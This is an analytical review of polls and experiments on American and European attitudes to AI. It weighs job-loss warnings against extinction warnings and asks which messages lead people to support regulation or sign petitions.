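Making people choose between concerns shows which ones they rank highest, but the result depends on how the pollster groups them. Navigator found that majorities worried about every item on its list, then asked people to choose their top two. Forty-four per cent chose safety and security, 35 per cent chose the economy, and 35 per cent chose effects on society such as fake content and dependence on AI. These figures do not show whether people worry more about human survival or jobs, because both categories included other concerns. Safety and security covered cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons as well as AI threatening humanity, so someone worried mainly about voice-cloning scams could have chosen it. The economic category combined job losses with a stock market bubble and a possible crash.

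Quinnipiac's forced-choice question is more informative about safety. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Existential-risk messages usually describe AI systems that escape control, so the larger group may find a warning about criminals or hostile governments more convincing. The question didn't include jobs, so its results can't be used to rank job loss against these concerns.

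Open questions don't suggest answers, but their wording still affects which worries people mention. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports polling of over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. When people explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, they mainly mentioned false information, misuse by bad actors and a lack of control and regulation. Job loss was not among these main reasons, perhaps because few people would call a layoff "unsafe". The Existential Risk Observatory's question asks only about extinction, and nobody would list unemployment as a cause of that. A fair open question would ask what, if anything, worries people about AI.

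### Where AI ranks among other issues

AI was a minor political issue until recently. In June 2025, Seismic, a foundation that studies public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, only 6 per cent of the American voters in The Argument's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues.

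Navigator regularly asks Americans to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. No other issue Navigator tested gained as much over the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and healthcare (41 per cent).

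A threefold rise is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. It followed the summer's incidents and came during an election campaign. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so warnings about safety were reaching people. But layoffs were also in the news, and the answers to Navigator's question don't show why people chose AI.

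The list may also understate concern about AI and work. A bookkeeper who fears that software will replace her could choose "jobs and the economy" instead of AI, but a person who fears extinction has no similar alternative on the list. Campaigners who want to make AI itself a higher public priority might therefore gain more from warning about survival, while warnings about jobs might add to concern about an issue that already ranks second.

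In a June poll by the research company Public First, AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a concern (GZERO Media, 2026). The poll covered countries ranging from the United States and Germany to Nigeria and Vietnam, so it doesn't contradict the American ranking, but AI's low position in US polls may not hold elsewhere.

### Worry over time

Reports conflict on whether worry about losing control of AI has fallen. By one account, Seismic found that it had nearly halved, from 67 to 36 per cent. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, instead describe it as steady, with around 60 per cent concerned. Their paper reports no such fall, and the Seismic survey it describes was run only once, in June 2025, so that survey can't have measured a change. The halving is not reliable evidence without a question, a date and a sample for each number.

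The claim of steadiness is also weak, because it rests on "various polls", in which different pollsters asked different questions. Such comparisons can produce almost any trend. For example, comparing The Argument's 27 per cent in June with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September would suggest that fear of extinction had nearly tripled, when the main change was in the question wording, from "likely" to "concerned".

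Surveys that repeat the same question are better evidence of a trend, and they suggest that concern about human extinction is rising. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals had risen from 42 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Overall concern must have risen too, unless moderates became much less worried.

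The Existential Risk Observatory's open question shows a steeper rise. The share of people who listed AI among three possible causes of extinction was 7 per cent in December 2022, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce the last jump of ten points. But the respondents were volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and may follow technology news more closely than most Americans. The upward trend is more believable than the 34 per cent figure, which the Observatory warns means little by itself. It also warns that some answers were not serious.

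Pew has tracked general unease about AI since 2021 by asking whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs, however, rose by seven points over the last two of those years. People who were already uneasy seem to have become more specific about what they feared.

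Small month-to-month changes deserve less attention. Reuters reported that a record 39 per cent of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The poll had a margin of error of three points, and the margin for a difference between two such polls is about four, so opinion may not have changed.

Anger about AI may have grown more than worry. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. If the movement researchers are right that anger leads to protest more readily than fear does, this increase may matter more to organisers than a further small rise in concern.

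### Cause and action

People who expect AI to destroy jobs are more likely to want restrictions on it, according to a March survey of 2,500 adults that asked whether government policy should restrict or promote AI (CBS News, 2026). But distrust of AI companies could explain both the expectation of job losses and the support for restrictions.

A hypothetical example shows how distrust of AI companies could account for a link between expecting job losses and wanting restrictions on AI. Suppose half the public distrusts AI companies, and in that half 90 per cent expect job losses and 80 per cent want restrictions. In the trusting half, 50 per cent expect job losses and 30 per cent want restrictions. Within each half, people who expect job losses are no more likely than others in that half to want restrictions. A pollster who ignored trust would still find that 62 per cent of those who expected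 job losses wanted restrictions, compared with 38 per cent of everyone else. Despite this large gap, a campaign that persuaded more people to expect job losses would not increase support for restrictions.

Distrust is common enough to make this a serious possibility. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78 per cent said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Comparing people with similar levels of trust would help, but pollsters can never be sure they have measured everything that matters.

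Headline percentages are even less informative than CBS's comparison, because they don't show whether the same people hold two views. In the British survey, 57 per cent expected widespread unemployment and 66 per cent wanted close regulation, so the share who held both views could be anywhere from 23 to 57 per cent. At the lower end of that range, people who expected unemployment would be less likely than others to want regulation.

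In the one overlap that The Argument published, 25 per cent of all voters surveyed thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two issues. Since 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only about 2 per cent both held that belief and ranked AI in their top two. In total, 6 per cent ranked AI that highly, so about two-thirds of them did not think it was likely to cause extinction. This is evidence against the idea that belief in extinction made AI a priority for most of these voters, though it does not show whether the others chose AI because of jobs. The fractions are approximate because of rounding, and the survey took place before AI rose in salience that autumn.

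The headline's claim that the 25 per cent "don't care" is overstated. They could choose from only two answers, and some of them might still sign a petition about AI. To find out, a pollster would have to record each person's main concern and ask some months later whether they had signed a petition, donated or protested, preferably checking the answers against a campaign's records.

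## Experiments on whether job-loss warnings raise support for AI restrictions

### Exposed occupations and support for regulation

Distrust of AI companies may lead people both to expect job losses and to want AI restrictions, without the first causing the second. Comparing occupations partly avoids this problem. Most people chose their line of work before ChatGPT existed, so distrust of AI companies can't have influenced their choice. Researchers score jobs for occupational exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could perform. If danger to their own jobs makes people want restrictions, translators should want them more than roofers do, because translators' work is more exposed.

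Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant difference between occupations in support for AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strong in all seven countries and rose with age, education and income. Lundgren and Tallberg take the similarity across occupations as a sign that people in all kinds of jobs worry about displacement. Another possible explanation is that "AI requires regulation" is so easy to agree with that people in different jobs give similar answers. The analysis also compared groups of occupations with people outside the labour force, which is a less sensitive test than scoring each job for exposure to AI.

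People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Distrust could still be an underlying cause of support for regulation, because it may lead people to see AI as risky. The analysis held perceived risk constant, so it would not have shown an effect that worked this way.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among those who expected AI to affect them personally and weaker among those who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, although such office jobs tend to score high on indices of exposure to language models. For AI in policing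 and warfare, people preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between the two, which does not help unions that want laws on it.

Exposure to AI may predict so little because it can benefit people as well as harm them. Software that drafts contracts may eliminate a paralegal's job and make her boss richer. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked people in Britain about risks and opportunities separately because each could affect their politics differently. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that exposure to AI was associated with support for the mainstream right, whereas people who lost out from earlier automation tended to turn against mainstream parties. Exposure indices also differ in which jobs they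 rate as vulnerable, so results may depend on which index a researcher uses.

People who worry about their own jobs do not always worry about AI's effects on society. *What is Work For?* (2026) measured the two worries separately in 6,224 people. Those who worked mainly for status were very concerned about their own jobs but less concerned about the wider effects of AI. People with a transactional attitude to work worried most about the wider effects.

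Beliefs about who wins and loses from AI predict policy views better than occupation does. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, then used a statistical method to group them by their pattern of answers. They found four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who thought AI would replace workers and harm consumers favoured policies to delay or stop job loss, which might include bans on some automated systems. The optimists preferred retraining and education. The paper appeared in 2026, but the survey dates from November 2023. Caltech lists two other journal articles based on the same survey, so agreement among this team's papers is not always independent evidence.

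Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate, and on their political orientation. In the seven-country survey, by contrast, left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation.

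Beliefs about AI's harms and views on AI policy are strongly linked partly because they are so similar. A person who already wants a ban on AI may well tell a pollster that AI is harmful. Experiments are a better way to test whether a warning about job loss changes people's policy views.

### Three speeches about AI and work

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. After some questions about robots, AI and jobs, 3,304 randomly chosen people went straight to questions about policy. The others first read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

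In the pessimistic speech, which 2,650 people read, the politician warned that some occupations would become outdated, that jobs would be scarcer and worse paid, and that "tech tycoons" would take more and more of the benefits. The politician promised to protect workers from AI and automation. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and less routine work, and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing.

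Among people who read no speech, 64 per cent said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0 points, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points. When people gave their reasons for or against intervention, readers of the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses.

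These differences are clear, and the speeches caused them, because participants were assigned at random. The differences may understate the effect of a first warning, because the people who read no speech had also just answered several screens of questions about machines and jobs.

But "intervene" is broad enough to include subsidies for AI companies. The researchers also let people choose as many as they liked of nine policies, and the warning had much less effect on these choices. Support for regulating AI and large technology companies rose slightly after all three speeches. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, it rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech, in which a politician warned about jobs, and by 2.4 points after the optimistic one, in which a politician praised AI. Perhaps any speech about AI makes people want someone to oversee it.

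The exception was a tax on companies that use robots, the only one of the nine policies that directly penalised replacing workers. In the same group, support for the tax rose by 2.4 points after the pessimistic speech and fell by 1.6 points after the optimistic one. The list had no ban on replacing workers and no pause. Its item on stronger regulation was mainly about personal data and facial recognition, so someone who had just read about lost jobs had little reason to see that regulation as the remedy.

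### From 100 people to three signatures

After the policy questions, the researchers offered everyone a choice of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches. One asked politicians to protect workers, one to promote AI and automation, and one to do both. People could also choose not to sign any. The table applies the estimated effects to 100 people in each group.

| Out of 100 people | No speech | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
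|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say politicians should intervene | 64 | 71 | 68 | 61 |
| Say they would sign one of the petitions | 45 | 46 | 42 | 42 |
| Say they would sign the petition to protect workers | 17 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who thought politicians should act by about seven percentage points, but it raised the share willing to sign anything by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively, and both falls are unlikely to be due to chance.

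At the end of the survey, people who had agreed to sign received a link to their petition. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, and about 3% did. Of the roughly 4,900 people who had said they would sign, 320 did, or about one in fifteen.

Follow-through also differed between the petitions. The balanced petition received 52 per cent of the signatures, the petition to protect workers 36 per cent and the petition to promote AI 12 per cent. For every 100 people surveyed, about 16 said they would sign the petition to protect workers and one did. About as many said they would sign the balanced petition, which received 1.5 signatures. About 11 said they would sign the petition to promote AI, but only about one in thirty of them did.

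The Dutch peace campaigners of the 1980s lost far fewer people at this step, since about 70 of every 100 people who meant to sign their petition did so. Part of the difference probably comes from the survey itself. The researchers had promised anonymity and then sent people to a public website, though they added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that the first people to sign would not fear being identified. The polling company also would not let them show the link immediately after the question, so people reached it only after further questions about their jobs, trust in institutions and attitude to risk. By then a paid respondent had little reason to stay. A campaigner asking in person would surely collect more than one signature from fifteen people who had just agreed to sign.

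Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States alone. Reaching that number would require giving every American adult a 15-minute survey on AI and then offering them a petition. The more useful finding for campaigners is that the share of people who say they would sign can be fifteen times the share who do. Many message tests rely on such stated intentions.

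### Does politicising AI put people off?

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced speeches, but the result for the pessimistic speech doesn't support it. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The true effect could therefore be a rise or a fall, but a large one is unlikely.

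The results were similar among the 8,846 people who made few mistakes in the questions about their speech. The optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered their willingness to sign by about 6.5 points, and the pessimistic speech again had no significant effect. Excluding inattentive readers can distort a comparison, because people who read no speech had fewer chances to show that they weren't paying attention. Still, there is no sign that a clear warning about jobs put people off signing.

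The results suggest that the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign a petition, while the warning left willingness about the same. The optimistic speech worked mainly by persuading people not to sign the petition to protect workers. The balanced speech drew people away from the petition to promote AI, and many of them signed nothing. These results offer some comfort to politicians who want to calm the public, but they are discouraging for campaigners because the warning changed opinions without increasing willingness to sign.

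The wording of the speech may partly explain the result. The politician described a danger and promised in the next paragraph to deal with it, so a reader who believed the promise might reasonably conclude that a petition was unnecessary. Union organisers, by contrast, usually tell members that nothing will happen unless they act. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the promise, researchers would have to give some people a speech with the warning but not the promise.

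The average also hides a response among people over 65. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign at least one petition by 6.7 points and their willingness to sign the one protecting workers by 7.7 points. The researchers examined more than a dozen groups, so a few apparent effects should turn up by chance, but this one is about four times its standard error and is hard to dismiss. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, so they were presumably thinking of their children, their grandchildren or the country.

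Occupational exposure made a smaller difference. In the half of the sample with the most exposed jobs, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 2.9 points. It hardly changed the share willing to sign any petition, so most of the gain came from people who would otherwise have chosen a different one. None of the speeches significantly raised how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the speeches worked through concern about society, and the response of the over-65s fits that conclusion well.

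The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, and found no lasting differences between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. A follow-up of this size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which may have distracted participants from the issue. One speech is also likely to have less effect than a campaign that repeats its message for months.

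### Workers who watched AI do their job

People who read a politician's speech about "certain occupations" can assume it refers to someone else's job. *What if you see it?*, an experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, made that harder by showing some workers a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The sample was about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, drawn from 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI.

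On average, the video made workers more optimistic about the technology, but according to the European University Institute, a substantial share felt more threatened. Threatened workers became more supportive of regulating technology and of redistribution, and warmer towards "backlash" parties, while optimistic workers moved in the opposite direction.

An average can hide a split like this one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 workers watch such a video. Support for AI regulation falls by 5 points among the 60 who feel reassured and rises by 7.5 points among the 40 who feel threatened. Average support does not change, so a campaigner who can choose an audience should also look at the effect on each group.

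The contrast between threatened and optimistic workers is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. The experiment randomly assigned workers to see the video, but whether they felt threatened by it was not random. Workers who were already insecure or hostile to technology companies may have been more likely to feel threatened. The contrast therefore leaves open whether fear changed their policy views or whether something earlier caused both.

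The effect on redistribution is also uncertain. Battiston and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the study, report that the video affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Both accounts could be correct if people who felt threatened and people who felt optimistic shifted their views on redistribution in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out. Under both accounts, the video affected views on restricting the technology. This is consistent with the earlier Spanish research, in which worried workers wanted governments to slow technology down more than they wanted compensation.

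### Forecasts and hands-on use

In the experiment on psychological distance described earlier, Menon and Zhang tested whether the date of a threat matters. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults into a control group and three groups who read that experts expected AI to replace workers in professions ranging from software engineering to nursing. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

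*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that reading any of the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment when the three groups were combined, but did not change support for limiting automation, a universal basic income or retraining. Haslberger and colleagues describe similar results from earlier experiments by Zhang, in which information about automation risks, both general and specific to people's own jobs, changed what people believed about those risks but not what they wanted from government.

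Menon and Zhang's timeline experiment makes a large effect on policy views unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. With 2,440 people in four groups, it could not reliably detect a shift of less than about five points in support for a policy. In the three-country experiment, the speeches moved support for particular policies by only two or three points in most cases, and detecting those shifts took more than 11,000 people.

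Haslberger and colleagues had some people work with ChatGPT and others without it, and gave neither group a warning about job loss. Using ChatGPT left average job fears unchanged and reduced support for limits on AI, but its effect on job fears differed between subgroups. Among people without a university degree, 6 per cent of those who worked without ChatGPT thought they would probably lose their job because they lacked technological skills, compared with 14 per cent of those who used it. Among women, the share fell from 13 per cent without ChatGPT to 7 per cent with it.

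The participants without degrees also moved furthest towards supporting government help with jobs, unemployment benefits and training. The risk-insurance account may have been right about them, since using the technology made them feel less secure and they wanted more protection from the state. But they feared a colleague who was better with technology, which is a reason to ask for training, not to restrict AI. Like the graduates, they became less favourable to government limits on AI. The groups were small, and Haslberger and colleagues treat the differences by education as suggestive until someone repeats the study.

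Trying a tool also differs from hearing a warning about it, because the user sees its benefits immediately. This experiment therefore doesn't show that warnings backfire, though it suggests that people who use AI comfortably at work may be harder for campaigners to persuade that AI should be limited.

### Automation compared with offshoring

In 2024, Borwein and colleagues tested whether people would support political candidates who promised to protect workers, and varied the threat to those workers. Battiston and colleagues report that these promises won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was an economic shock such as offshoring, in which companies move jobs abroad.

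The comparison holds the harm roughly constant, since a worker who loses a job to software is no better off than one who loses it to a foreign factory. If voters reward protection less when software takes the job, the size of the harm can't be the whole reason. Voters may find it natural to stop a company from moving jobs abroad but see new technology as inevitable or as progress. They may also prefer to blame a foreign culprit, for the reasons Gallego and Kurer gave.

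This suggests why politicians were slow to take up AI and jobs even though most of the public wanted intervention. In the three-country study, researchers also checked party leaders' Facebook posts and the main parties' platforms, and found little about AI or automation in either. A politician choosing whether to campaign on AI or on trade or immigration had an obvious reason to choose trade or immigration. However, the comparison measured support for candidates, so it does not show whether people would support a law against replacing workers with AI if asked directly.

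### Why the results differ

The four experiments that measured policy views after some contact with AI, or with claims about it, appear to contradict one another.

| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | What they read, watched or did | Support for limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | July 2023 | 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts | Used ChatGPT for office tasks | Fell |
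| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | 2,440 US adults | Forecasts of AI replacing workers | No detectable change |
| Battiston and colleagues | October–November 2024 | 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy | Pessimistic speech about jobs | More demand for "intervention"; regulation up no more than after an optimistic speech |
| Anelli and colleagues | By 2025 | About 6,000 workers in exposed occupations in Germany, Italy and the US | Video of ChatGPT doing their main task | Rose among threatened workers, fell among optimistic ones |

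Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people saw. People took general warnings as news about the economy, and most did not apply them to themselves. The speeches did not change people's estimates of their own risk, and the forecasts raised worry only modestly. The video was about each viewer's own work, so viewers had to decide whether it was good or bad news for them, and they reached different conclusions. General warnings therefore tend to produce small shifts in the same direction, while personal demonstrations produce larger shifts that partly cancel out. A union that shows its members what AI can do in their trade can expect some of them to be pleased by it.

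The policy a survey asks about matters at least as much. Respondents were more willing to say that politicians should do something than to choose a particular remedy, and their support for a remedy depended on whether it addressed the threat they had been warned about. Support for a tax on robots rose after a warning about jobs, while support for data rules or breaking up big technology companies rose no more than it did after praise of AI. Support for basic income and retraining didn't change in the American timeline experiment, although both would help people who lose their jobs to AI. To test whether fear for jobs increases support for AI restrictions, researchers should ask about a restriction that would save jobs, which most of these studies didn't do.

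None of these experiments tested a warning about creative displacement. Some writers in the video experiment may have watched ChatGPT do their work, but no participant in any of the experiments read that companies had trained AI on artists' work without consent, which is the grievance that creative workers put first. Such a warning has an identifiable wrongdoer and a specific remedy, and the politician's speech had neither. It might therefore be more effective than the speech, or it might be less effective because fewer people make their living from art.

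The timing of the studies limits all of these results. When Haslberger and colleagues ran theirs, ChatGPT was eight months old, and only 30 per cent of participants used it at least once a week. In early 2024, Menon and Zhang asked Americans to imagine software engineers losing their work to AI. UC Merced reports that the researchers thought the 2060 forecast may have raised worry most because people found it more credible than the earlier dates. Because employers were citing AI in about a fifth of announced US job cuts by the end of 2026, few readers would now find a warning about 2030 far-fetched.

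That could change the results in either direction. People should respond more to a warning they believe than to one they doubt. But a warning can have an effect in an experiment only if it contains information that the control group doesn't already have, and 71 per cent of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who has read about layoffs all year may learn nothing from another paragraph about them, so an experiment would find no effect even if the layoffs had changed that person's mind. *AI labor politics*, a review of the research, notes that it is still unclear whether the effects of such information on workers' preferences lead to changes in elections or policy. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after AI arrives in their workplace, and record what they sign and how they vote.

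## Tests that rank job-loss messages against extinction messages

The Seismic Foundation compared warnings about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues reported the results in November. In the online test, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children were close behind, and those about existential risk came last.

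### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

Seismic used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a method that market researchers use to compare products and slogans. For each question, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, so each message was shown about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message is:

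score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people saw a hypothetical job-loss message 3,540 times, and chose it as most compelling 1,416 times and least compelling 531 times, its score would be (1,416 − 531) ÷ 3,540, or 0.25. A hypothetical extinction message seen the same number of times, but chosen as most compelling 531 times and least compelling 1,239 times, would score −0.20. A score of 1 would mean that people chose the message as most compelling every time they saw it, and −1 that they chose it as least compelling every time.

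Forced-choice questions are useful here because people call many AI concerns serious when they rate them one at a time. In a MaxDiff question with four messages, respondents must pick one as the worst even if they think all four are excellent.

However, the scores are only relative. Every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average roughly zero however good or bad the messages are. The low score for existential risk means that people found those messages less compelling than the others on the list, not necessarily that they found them off-putting. If Seismic had replaced the messages about children with less compelling ones, the extinction messages would probably have scored higher even if nobody had changed their mind about them.

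Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could noticeably change the theme's average. In one mental health message, the speaker called AI "a good therapist" that had left them doubting what was real. This message did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues still conclude that theme matters more than style, because messages about jobs and children did well in every style they tried. But they acknowledge that they could test only a few of the messages a campaigner might write, and someone else's extinction message might have done better than their three.

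### What a ranking without a control group can't show

Everyone in Seismic's test saw messages on a mix of themes. No group answered without seeing any, so Seismic could not tell what people would have done without the messages.

People could produce the same MaxDiff ranking of a job-loss message and an extinction message whether both messages help or one does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of people would sign a petition about AI without reading anything. If 9 per cent would sign after the job-loss message and 8 per cent after the extinction message, both messages would increase signing. If those figures were 5 and 3 per cent instead, the job-loss message would have no effect and the extinction message would reduce signing.

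Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But their test recorded which messages people chose, and people are poor judges of which messages will make them act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People said they preferred to be invited politely to local climate events, but an urgent call to attend got a better response.

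A ranking also counts everyone's choice equally, even though only a few people ever join a protest. If 90 people in 100 find an extinction message feeble but three of the other ten are alarmed enough to join a group, that message may produce more activists than a message about jobs that all 100 find fairly persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that warnings of death moved people who already work on AI safety, and suggest that those people are unusual. They probably are, but most protest groups are also made up of unusual people.

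Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they also bring mass death to mind. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation of why extinction messages fail, which relies partly on people's reluctance to think about death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to worries about global security at the time. That may be right, but it suggests that Americans will listen to a warning of catastrophe if they already take the weapon seriously. Extinction messages may fail more because people find it hard to believe that AI could take over than because they don't want to think about dying.

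### The focus groups

Seismic also held focus groups, which give a reason to doubt that first place in the ranking would lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs and often talked about respect and being replaceable, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

They talked about children differently, bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. People are unlikely to blame those deaths on a failure to adapt to AI. A worker who sees keeping up with AI as a personal duty may find a message about jobs the most compelling of the four shown, because it describes a private worry well, but respond by retraining instead of campaigning. To get that worker to sign a petition, a campaigner would also have to show that employers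 and governments decide how companies use AI and could decide differently.

Two of the paper's four authors work at Seismic. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. None of these organisations had an obvious reason to please AI companies, but all had a position to argue for. The paper argues against extinction messages from psychology and earlier polls, then presents the message test as validation. The people who chose which extinction messages to test already expected them to fail. They weren't trying to dismiss the danger, though, and hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risk.

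### A trial that measured willingness to act

Trippenbach and colleagues called for controlled studies that measure behaviour as well as attitudes. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, came closer to such a study with a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* describes the trial as a test of 11 arguments, including job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction.

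Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. People mentioned job loss most often without prompting, even though they were less willing to act on it than on environmental harm.

The index sets the top argument at 100 and scores the others relative to it, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58 per cent of people would act. The scores also don't show how large the practical differences between the arguments are. If they are proportional to how much each argument raised the share of people willing to act, they could reflect rises of 10 percentage points for the environment, 5.8 for jobs and 1.4 for extinction, or rises of 2, 1.2 and 0.3 points. In the second case, a campaigner would lose little by choosing any of the three.

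If the lab divided the trial's participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one, so a gap of less than seven or eight points between two arguments could easily be due to chance. The order of arguments near the middle of the index is therefore less certain than the difference between the top and bottom arguments.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, compared with only about 3 per cent in the three-country experiment with politicians' speeches. The two studies differed in their petitions, their participants and how they presented the request, so the gap doesn't show that the British arguments were better. Still, the higher figure shows that a survey can lead a substantial share of its participants to take real action.

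The overall signing rate doesn't show which argument works best, because it combines people who read different ones. ZNetwork's account ranks the arguments by willingness to act but doesn't give a signing rate for each one. Comparing those rates would be the best test of the ranking, but it would need a bigger study. If about a quarter of people sign, researchers would need about 3,300 readers for each argument to reliably detect a three-percentage-point difference, which is nearly as many people as took part in the whole trial.

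Environmental arguments also changed views on AI policy in an online experiment reported by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa. Negative messages about AI and the environment raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The experiment didn't compare these messages with warnings about jobs or extinction, so it can't confirm the ranking that Social Change Lab found.

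### Anger

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. In the lab's results, it was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

Movement researchers had expected this, including the member of Social Change Lab who wrote in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. The finding would also help explain the focus group results, because people who think keeping up with AI is their own responsibility have nobody to be angry with, however worried they are.

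But the lab randomly assigned the arguments, not the emotions. People who already distrust technology companies may get angry at any argument about AI and sign any petition against it. If so, making other people angry would not get them to sign. A direct test would give two groups the same facts about layoffs and tell only one group who ordered the layoffs and who profited. If that group were angrier and signed more often, campaigners would have better grounds for trying to provoke anger.

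The finding also doesn't rule out any of the messages. An extinction message can describe a natural-sounding disaster, which is likely to frighten people, or blame the companies taking the risk. Job-loss messages vary in the same way. One that names an employer gives readers much more to be angry about than "automation will transform the labour market". Part of the gap between environmental harm and extinction on the index may come from how easily readers could identify a culprit in each text.

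Social Change Lab's funding gives some reason for caution about the environmental result. The lab posted its proposal for the research on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, and listed the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and others as supporters over the previous year. That list covers the lab's work in general and doesn't show who paid for the trial. According to ZNetwork, the Climate Emergency Fund gave more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article that reports the lab's results also urges other foundations to fund these campaigns.

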